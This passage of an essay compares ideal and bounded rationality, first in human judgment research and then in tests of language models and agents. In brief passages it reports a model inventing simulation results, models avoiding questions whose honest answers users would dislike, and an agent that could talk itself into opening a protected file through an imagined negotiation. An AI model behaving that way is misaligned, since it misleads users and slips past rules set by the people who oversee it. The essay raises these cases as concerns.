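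The second answer is excellent by the standard of accuracy but makes things worse by the standard of coherence. Someone whose credences in 50 answers average 0.67 should expect to get 33 or 34 of them right, and these people expected 26. Gigerenzer can reply that confidence in a single answer isn't a probability. But a person who bets on single answers at 67% while expecting to be right 52% of the time will lose money and could have foreseen the loss.

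The choice of standard may also explain why people look good at moving but bad at choosing. Psychologists generally find that people reach for a lift button or place a foot on a wet stone almost as well as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an experiment by Andreas Jarvstad and colleagues (2013), who gave people a pointing task, an arithmetic task and a choice between gambles. People did about equally well at all three by the usual standard for movement, but looked poor at all three by the usual standard for choices. For example, someone who always picks a gamble worth 99 over one worth 100 chooses wrongly every time but still gets 99% of the available value.

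### When ignoring information helps

Gigerenzer's alternative, ecological rationality, judges a way of thinking by how well it works in the environment where people use it, so it does not count every bias as a fault.

Many people think that a fair coin is more likely to land heads, heads, heads, tails than heads four times in a row. In four flips the two sequences are equally likely, each with a probability of 1/16. But the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren point out that people see longer runs of flips and remember only part of them. In five flips, three heads followed by tails turns up somewhere in 4 of the 32 possible results, and four heads in a row in only 3. Someone who has watched many such runs and noticed which patterns appear has learned something true, though it doesn't answer the question the experimenter asked.

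The bolder claim is that a rule can do better because it ignores information, even when using that information would take no effort. Suppose a café sells an average of 50 cakes on wet days and 54 on dry days, with a standard deviation of 10 in each case. The owner has to estimate these averages from a few days' records. She can average the wet and dry days separately, or ignore the weather and use one average for all days.

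Her expected squared error is the rule's squared bias plus its variance, which is how much its estimates would vary from one set of records to another. Separate averages have no bias. A single average is off by 2 in the long run, which adds 4 to the expected squared error, but it uses twice as many days, so its variance is half as large.

| Days of each kind on record | Separate averages | One average for all days |
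|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 4 + 12.5 = 16.5 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 4 + 4.2 = 8.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

With up to 12 days of each kind in her records, the owner does better if she ignores the weather. If she uses the detailed rule, she treats chance variation in the records as a pattern, which statisticians call overfitting.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression on 20 sets of real data. The task was to say which of two things scored higher, such as which of two German cities had more people. Take-the-best decides by the most reliable clue that distinguishes the two, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weighs all the clues together. The researchers fitted each method to half of the cases. On those cases, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the other half, take-the-best was right 71%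 of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used fewer than three clues on average.

Most retellings of this result leave out three points in regression's favour. The margin between regression and take-the-best was small, and the contest left out standard machine-learning programs, which other researchers later found to do as well as take-the-best. Ranking the clues beforehand may also be most of the work involved in using take-the-best.

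The contest also doesn't show that less information is better for an ideal agent, since an ideal agent wouldn't use regression. With four days of each kind on record, the café owner would do better than either rule if she started from the single average and moved about a quarter of the way towards the separate ones, which would give an expected squared error of about 15.5. An ideal Bayesian does something like this automatically, because its prior beliefs keep it from reading too much into a few days. But the owner would need a good idea of how much weather affects cake sales to choose the right fraction. If she has none, the crude rule may be the best she can do.

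Thorstad argues more generally that every heuristic does badly somewhere, so a laboratory failure doesn't prove that people are irrational to use it. A critic has to show that it often fails in the conditions where people rely on it. This seems right, but defenders then need evidence too, since success at comparing German cities doesn't show that judging by resemblance works well in a courtroom.

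### Anchoring

Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. This pull towards a starting number is called anchoring, and it is hard to explain by how people interpret the word "probable", since the questions didn't use it.

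Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman argued in 2018 that anchoring bias can result from a sensible use of limited time. In their model, the mind starts at the anchor and proposes a series of random changes. It accepts a change if the new number fits its knowledge better, and sometimes even if it doesn't. After very many steps the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes about the same time, and the early steps remove most of the bias while later ones remove less and less.

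Suppose the first guess is 16 units too low, each adjustment halves the error, and the penalty is 1 point per unit of error plus 1.5 points for the time each adjustment takes.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Error plus time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 |

The best policy is to stop after three adjustments, when the estimate is still 2 too low. Anyone who follows this policy will err towards the anchor every time, but would do worse overall if they kept adjusting to remove the error.

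Lieder and colleagues showed that the model reproduces ten known findings about anchoring. One is that rewarding accuracy reduces anchoring more reliably when people come up with the anchor themselves than when the experimenter supplies it. They also ran two experiments that controlled what participants knew and separately varied the penalties for taking time and for being wrong. As the model predicts, people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether they had generated the anchor or been given it.

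That is good evidence that people respond to the costs, but weaker evidence that they stop at the best point, since someone who always adjusts half as much as they should could show the same pattern. The model also explains where people stop more convincingly than where they start. Starting from a rough guess makes sense, but a number from a wheel isn't a guess. Perhaps the first question forces people to consider that number, and starting afresh would take effort. In that case, they are doing the best they can from a bad starting point that the experimenter gave them.

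### Do abler people make fewer mistakes?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West devised a test of whether the experimenters or the participants were wrong. If the usual answer to the Linda problem is the intelligent one, intelligent people should give it at least as often as others. They gave the problem to 150 students, and 121 gave the usual answer. The 29 who did not had scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

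This counts against the view that people who pick the feminist bank teller are just better at understanding conversation, but it isn't decisive, because students who do well on tests may also be quicker to guess what a tester wants. The argument also doesn't support the experimenters on problems like the one about the cab, where Stanovich and West did not find that abler students were more likely to give the textbook answer. In 2008 they reported that many biases, including anchoring, had almost no connection with ability. The Linda effect had none either when each person judged only one of the two statements, which fits Kahneman's view that people need a cue before they correct themselves.

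Defenders of resource rationality, the standard that weighs the benefit of a way of thinking against the time and effort it takes, can accept all of this. If thinking is easier for some people, they should do more of it and make fewer errors. So the finding is evidence against the view that there was no error, but not against the view that avoiding it wasn't worth the effort. Biases that don't vary with ability are harder to explain on the second view.

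### Can a bounded standard excuse anything?

Critics suspect that this kind of defence is too easy. In the anchoring example, stopping after three adjustments is best if the effort of each is between 1 and 2. Stopping after two is best if it is between 2 and 4, and not adjusting at all is best if it is more than 8. Wherever a participant stops, some level of effort would make her choice rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that researchers who explain behaviour as the best response to an environment often change the goal or the environment when the behaviour doesn't fit. Gigerenzer makes the same complaint about representativeness.

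The remedy is to fix the costs before looking at the behaviour they are supposed to explain. If our participant stops after three adjustments, her cost per step is between 1 and 2. If we then quadruple the penalty for errors, she should stop after exactly five adjustments at the same cost per step. If she still stops after three, the explanation is wrong, at least for her, and we can't save it by supposing that she has suddenly become more tired. Lieder and colleagues use roughly this method in their experiments, where they set part of the cost themselves. An explanation that passes such a test has earned some trust, but many published defences of human biases have not, because they rest on a cost estimated from the error itself.

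Another test is to raise the stakes. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi several classic problems, including ones on base rates and anchoring. Some could earn more than a month's income for a right answer, a hundred times the usual payment. These students took about 40% longer than those offered the usual amount, so they were trying, but their answers were only slightly better or no better.

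If people made these errors only to save effort, offering them a month's income should have eliminated the errors. A defender can say that the students lacked a method, and that effort doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to do with a base rate. That may well be true, but it excuses the errors as a lack of knowledge rather than a way to save effort. It also works less well for the Linda problem than for the cab problem, because nearly everyone can see within seconds that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers once somebody points it out. And it is unclear whether not having learned a method is the kind of limit that should excuse anyone, since people can learn it in an afternoon.

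It remains difficult to tell whether people make a mistake because the calculation takes too much effort or because they misunderstood the question. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. Sometimes they would get the contents of one box at random, which is a lottery, and sometimes the average of all the boxes. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the second arrangement is worth exactly $2.50, with no risk. People misvalued it in much the same way as the lottery, and Oprea concluded that many supposed attitudes to risk are mistakes people make because the problem is complicated.

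Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2025. They found that most participants had got at least one question about the instructions wrong, and that those who had got none wrong valued the certain payments much more accurately. Their objection is close to the one Hertwig and Gigerenzer made about Linda, but here it counts against the bounded-rationality explanation, because the answers of people who didn't know what they were being offered aren't evidence of how hard it was to work out its value.

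## How should artificial agents be judged?

Psychologists often can't tell whether a person got a problem wrong because it took too much effort or because she misread it, and they can't wipe her memory and ask again. Testers have more control over a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in reply. They can ask it the same question a thousand times in fresh conversations, switch its reasoning on or off, and count every word it produces before it answers.

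Researchers can judge the same artificial agent by both ideal and bounded rationality. Some tests check whether a model's choices and probabilities are coherent, as ideal rationality requires. Others measure what it achieves relative to the resources it uses, or check whether it declines to answer when a guess would probably be wrong.

### Are its choices coherent?

The early results seem to contradict each other. In *STEER* (2024), Raman, Amouyal and colleagues listed 64 elements of economic rationality and tested 14 models on 49 of them with multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did very well up to level 5 but no better than chance from level 9, where it had to find the best reply to another player's move. Yet in a 2023 experiment described in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an older model, GPT-3.5, scored higher than human subjects for consistency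 when dividing budgets between two goods. It averaged more than 0.997 on an index where 1 means that a single utility function could explain every choice.

Both results can be right, because the budget tasks tested only whether choices were consistent, while Raman and colleagues asked questions that had right answers. An agent can get a perfect score for consistency by always spending half its money on each good, without considering what the goods are for.

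Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They concluded that models have coherent values, and that more capable models have more coherent values.

Choosing between descriptions of tasks has no consequences for a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. They then counted how often a model's choices among three options formed a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When the tasks were questions from the website Quora, circles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models tend to pick the option in a particular position, which can produce circles by itself. Without the models most prone to this habit, the correlation was −0.60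 for the Quora questions and only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but the trend may partly reflect just that more capable models are less prone to this habit.

Coherent preferences aren't necessarily good ones. All 20 models tended to avoid questions when the asker wouldn't like the honest answer. An assistant that always did this could be perfectly coherent, but it would be useless to anyone who needed to hear bad news.

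Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. A ladder might run from a rare frog surviving in one pond to its recovery across a continent. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times per statement. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

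On average, the 16 model configurations did this for 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with a statement. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, did so for 80.1%. When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So they could tell which version was better but didn't reliably apply this when comparing each version with something else.

The test is strict, since one odd answer out of 20 can make a ladder fail, and most models' choices did roughly follow the ladders. Still, the results don't fit the claim that coherence grows with scale. The table gives the scores for one family of models, from smallest to largest.

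| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The two 2026 papers differ on scale partly because they test different things. A model needs only a ranking to avoid circular preferences among a fixed set of options, but to pass the ladder test, its ranking must also respond sensibly when the options change. The ladder test therefore matters more for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation.

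Testers also have to decide how much randomness to allow, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two thresholds for choices among seven moral principles. The looser one requires a model to follow a single ranking at least half the time in every pair of principles, and the stricter one requires at least 90%. A model that follows its ranking 70% of the time in every pair is therefore coherent only under the looser threshold.

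Some tests may even be stricter than rationality requires. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes a check that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged. Suppose commuters are equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city adds an identical blue bus. If half still drive and the rest split evenly between the buses, the odds of car against red bus go from 1:1 to 2:1, even though nobody has acted irrationally.

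### Are its probabilities coherent?

The best current models come close to the ideal in a recent test of probability judgment. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models problems like the following. Several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the *Gazette*, may be careful or careless. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that the *Gazette* is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct figures are 0.258 for a careful *Gazette*, 0.114 for closure if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be

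0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A coherent model's direct answer matches the sum computed from its other answers, even if all of them are wrong. The average gap between the two was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had an average gap equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%.

Berg and colleagues found no connection between consistency and accuracy among the economists they studied. Potash found one in every model, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The connection is partly arithmetic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one is far from the truth. Incoherence is therefore a useful warning when nobody knows the right answer, though it doesn't show which answer to distrust. When the two answers conflicted badly, the direct answer was usually the worse one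 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the sum was usually worse for Haiku.

Models may also do better on famous puzzles than on obscure ones. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the conjunction rule, which people break in the Linda problem. Three never broke it in English, and the worst did so on 10% of items. But all five got between 28% and 33% of "dose-response" comparisons the wrong way round. The Linda problem appears in many textbooks, so a model's success on it may be weak evidence of how it handles probabilities in general.

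### What does the answer cost?

The two most coherent models in Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, produced 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came third, produced about 16,900. The whole test cost $4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 with Grok 4.7, which was less coherent. No model was more coherent when it reasoned longer about the same question. A standard that penalizes models for reasoning longer would put the top two even further ahead.

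Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, propose measuring waste directly. They compare what an agent spends with the least that would have been enough:

excess = (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

Cost here combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read. Replacing an icon on a web page, one of the tasks, has a minimum cost of 6 units. An agent that first reads all seven files in the project has a cost of 66.8, an excess of 10.1. Yin and Feng's method, E3, estimates the size of the task, tries the smallest plausible edit, and looks further only if a check fails. Its cost is 9.5, an excess of 0.59.

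They ran four ways of working on 121 simulated edits.

| Way of working | Edits completed | Average cost | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file first | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Follow a fixed routine | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29 (completed edits only) |
| Read the files a search turns up, and trace their links when needed | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |

E3 uses 85% fewer resources than reading everything, but reading everything is a weak baseline. E3 uses only 16% fewer than the sensible search in the third row, and the search had the lower excess on the hardest edits. This simulation didn't use a language model. When Yin and Feng gave GPT-4o five real edits, three times each, it never opened more than a few files, even when told to read everything first. It used 18% fewer tokens with E3's instructions than when told to read everything, but only 4% fewer than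 with a plain instruction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about how much current agents waste.

The measure is also harder on limited agents than it appears, because the minimum cost is what an agent would spend if it already knew exactly what the task needed. Suppose one edit in ten has a hidden complication, a check costs 2, and missing the complication costs 50. Checking every edit is worthwhile because it avoids an average loss of 5. But on an easy edit with a minimum cost of 6, an agent that checks spends 8 and gets an excess of 0.33, even though it wasted nothing by a bounded standard. Measuring waste by that standard would require comparing the agent with the best policy for someone who can't tell in advance which edits are easy.

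In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose grading an agent's whole run instead of only its result. They fault an agent whose runs are equally long for easy and hard questions. This avoids the problem of hindsight, since the agent only has to respond to difficulty it can detect. They have not yet tested any agents this way.

### When should it decline to answer?

An agent can also save effort by admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one loses c and declining is worth 0. Answering pays if the agent's probability p of being right satisfies

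p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses nine times as much, it needs to be more than 90% confident. If wrong answers lose nothing, as in many school exams, it should always guess. These rules are the same under ideal and bounded rationality, since neither requires an agent to know every fact.

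Models have some of the information they need to follow this rule. Upreti and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence is related to whether its answer is right. But they also report that models can fail to use such signals when choosing what to do.

One simple test is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly. A low rate doesn't by itself make a model better, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. One model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and guess on 60% of the rest, while another might answer 40 correctly and guess on 5% of the rest. The table gives their total scores.

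| Loss from each wrong answer | 60 right, guesses often | 40 right, seldom guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 3 | −12 | 31 |

The model that guesses more often is the better choice for a pub quiz but a terrible one for drug doses. No single rate of guessing suits both uses, so a model that serves both should be able to guess less often when the stakes are higher. Reporting a single rate doesn't show whether a model can do this.

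### Which limits count for a machine?

Thorstad proposed holding people's cognitive architecture fixed when judging them, because nobody can change it at the moment of choice. A model can't change its architecture while answering either, but its developer can retrain it later, and its user can often give it more time or another tool immediately.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show how much a model's performance can depend on whether it can reason and run code. They had models identify imaginary proteins from a series of experiments and compared their updated credences with those of an ideal Bayesian. Every model was far off without reasoning, but the newer ones got almost exactly the right answers on a simple version of the task when they could reason. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but had no way to run one, and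 it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and did as well as the ideal Bayesian.

A bounded standard shouldn't fault Gemini for failing to find the right numbers, because the model had no tools and couldn't have found them. But Gemini could have admitted that it hadn't run a simulation, so making up results was a fault even within its limits. The whole system, meaning the model together with its tools and instructions, lacked a tool that would have solved the problem with little computation, and that fault belongs to whoever built the system.

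Machines differ most from people in who can be blamed for their limits. If a person's working memory is too small for a problem, usually nobody is to blame. If a million times a day a model makes the same mistake, and a week of engineering would fix it, "it did the best it could" excuses the model but not the company. Developers have limited time and money, so a bounded standard applies to them too, with their budget held fixed instead of the model's. Bounded optimality, which compares a program with the best one its machine could run, already makes the designer responsible for finding that program, but it takes the machine as given.

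Whoever limits an agent's resources should also consider what the task is worth. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an ordinary operating system can cap a program's use of resources but has no information about the program's goal or whether continuing is worth the resources. That was tolerable when programs followed fixed instructions, but it is riskier with an agent that decides for itself what to try next.

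When a model runs in many conversations, it isn't obvious how many agents there are. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. When they put each question in a separate conversation, the answers allowed a Dutch book more than half the time in almost every test. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. Each conversation is like one of Hanson's spouses, mostly coherent on its own but exploitable as part of a couple. If a company lets the model bet with its money, a bookmaker can open two conversations and sell the model a bet in each that together guarantee a loss. The company should therefore care about coherence across conversations, even if a user who sees only one need not.

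### Working out what people want

Machines also judge people. An assistant that books a user's travel or chooses their news has to infer what they want, and much of the evidence is their behaviour, which reflects their mistakes as well as their wants. If they set an alarm for six and press snooze until seven, they may have wanted to get up and failed, or they may have wanted the sleep.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching can settle this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. Her behaviour π is the result:

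p(R) = π

The assistant sees a person's policy π and has to find her reward function R. But any R fits π if it is combined with a planner that ignores R and produces π. Even a complete record of what she would do in every situation wouldn't rule out any reward function.

Such planners look contrived, so one might hope to exclude them by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't work either. Anyone who had the true planner and the true reward could calculate her behaviour from them, so a description of the true pair can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. But each of these useless explanations is barely longer than a description of the behaviour:

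| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of responses |

A preference for simplicity therefore gives the assistant no good reason to pick the truth over these.

The same problem appears in a milder form in the models that engineers actually use. Many assume that people choose the better option more often but not always:

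probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is utility and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. Suppose she chooses sleep over getting up on 73% of mornings. If β is 1, sleep is better for her by 1. If β is 0.5, it is better by 2. If β is −1, she tends to choose the worse option, and getting up is better by 1. All three values fit her behaviour equally well, but an assistant that could get her an extra hour in bed only by making her worse off by 1.5 in other ways should do so only if β is 0.5.

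Inferring what people want is still possible despite the proof. People do it all day by bringing in assumptions, for instance that regret is a sign of a mistake. The proof shows that those assumptions can't come from the behaviour itself. Somebody therefore has to decide how rational the assistant should assume people are, which makes the choice between ideal and bounded rationality a practical one. If the assistant assumes ideal rationality, it will treat every mistake as something the person wanted and conclude that the woman likes pressing snooze. If it assumes that people save effort, it can recognise that someone who books the first decent hotel might have preferred another. If it thinks too little of people's judgment, it will overrule choices they meant to make.

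Language models seem to overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2024) had models predict and simulate people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to a simple rational rule, picking the highest average payoff, than to people's actual choices. In a second test, the models inferred what people wanted from their decisions, and their inferences closely matched those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others act rationally. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now two years old, so newer ones may do better. But training a model to agree with human observers wouldn't necessarily help, because the observers make the same mistake.

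### Agreements that nobody has time to negotiate

An AI system that knows what each person wants must still decide what to do when people want different things. Contractualism is the view that the right arrangement is the one everybody would agree to under fair conditions. Real negotiations take too long for most decisions, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement and decide case by case how much effort to spend on it. An AI system could apply an existing rule, simulate a negotiation or, when the stakes justify it, consult the people affected.

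In their formula, the system picks the method m with the highest value of

E[Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x) − C(m, x)]

where x is the arrangement that m leads to, each Δu is what one person gains from it compared with no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. For example, an AI agent needs a protected file from a colleague it can't reach. Say that obeying the rule against opening other people's files gives each of them a gain of 1, for a product of 1 at almost no cost. Simulating a negotiation costs 2. If it reveals that the colleague would gladly agree, and each would gain 3, the result is 9 − 2 = 7. If it only confirms the rule, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent should have just obeyed. To choose well it has to guess which kind of case it is in before doing the simulation, so the familiar regress about how much to think returns.

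The cost term also creates a technical problem, because it makes the best arrangement depend on the units used to measure each person's gains, which would otherwise make no difference. If everyone's utility numbers double, the product for two people grows fourfold and the product for ten people about a thousandfold, while the cost at most doubles. How much thinking is worthwhile then depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

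Levine and colleagues tested a simple version on four models, using 120 easy cases, in which the usual rule gives the right answer, and 120 hard ones, in which breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models that followed rules used few tokens but often got the hard cases wrong. Models that always simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect but used the most tokens. Models that first decided which method the case called for were in between on both accuracy and token use. These results show that a prompt can make a model vary its effort sensibly. They are weaker evidence that simulated bargaining finds the right answer, because the researchers wrote the answer key based on what such a bargain would produce.

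The method is also most dangerous in the hard cases. Only the simulated colleague has agreed to let the agent open the file. An agent that misjudges what people want, or that has something to gain from the file, could convince itself that almost any exception is justified. A rule such as "ask first" is crude, but it protects people from these errors, which are hard to detect given Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A proper calculation of the downsides would have to include the chance of such errors.

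Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, worry about making machines too much like us. People simplify moral problems because they can't keep track of everyone affected or follow the consequences very far. A machine that learns to copy their judgments may copy the simplifications too, even if it could do without them. Kanwal and colleagues want an AI system's moral reasoning to expand as its resources grow, and they score it by how far its decisions fall short of those an unlimited agent with the same values would make. That goal is sensible if the system's values are right. If they are wrong, more capacity will make the system better at pursuing them, so some human limits may be worth keeping until someone can check those values.
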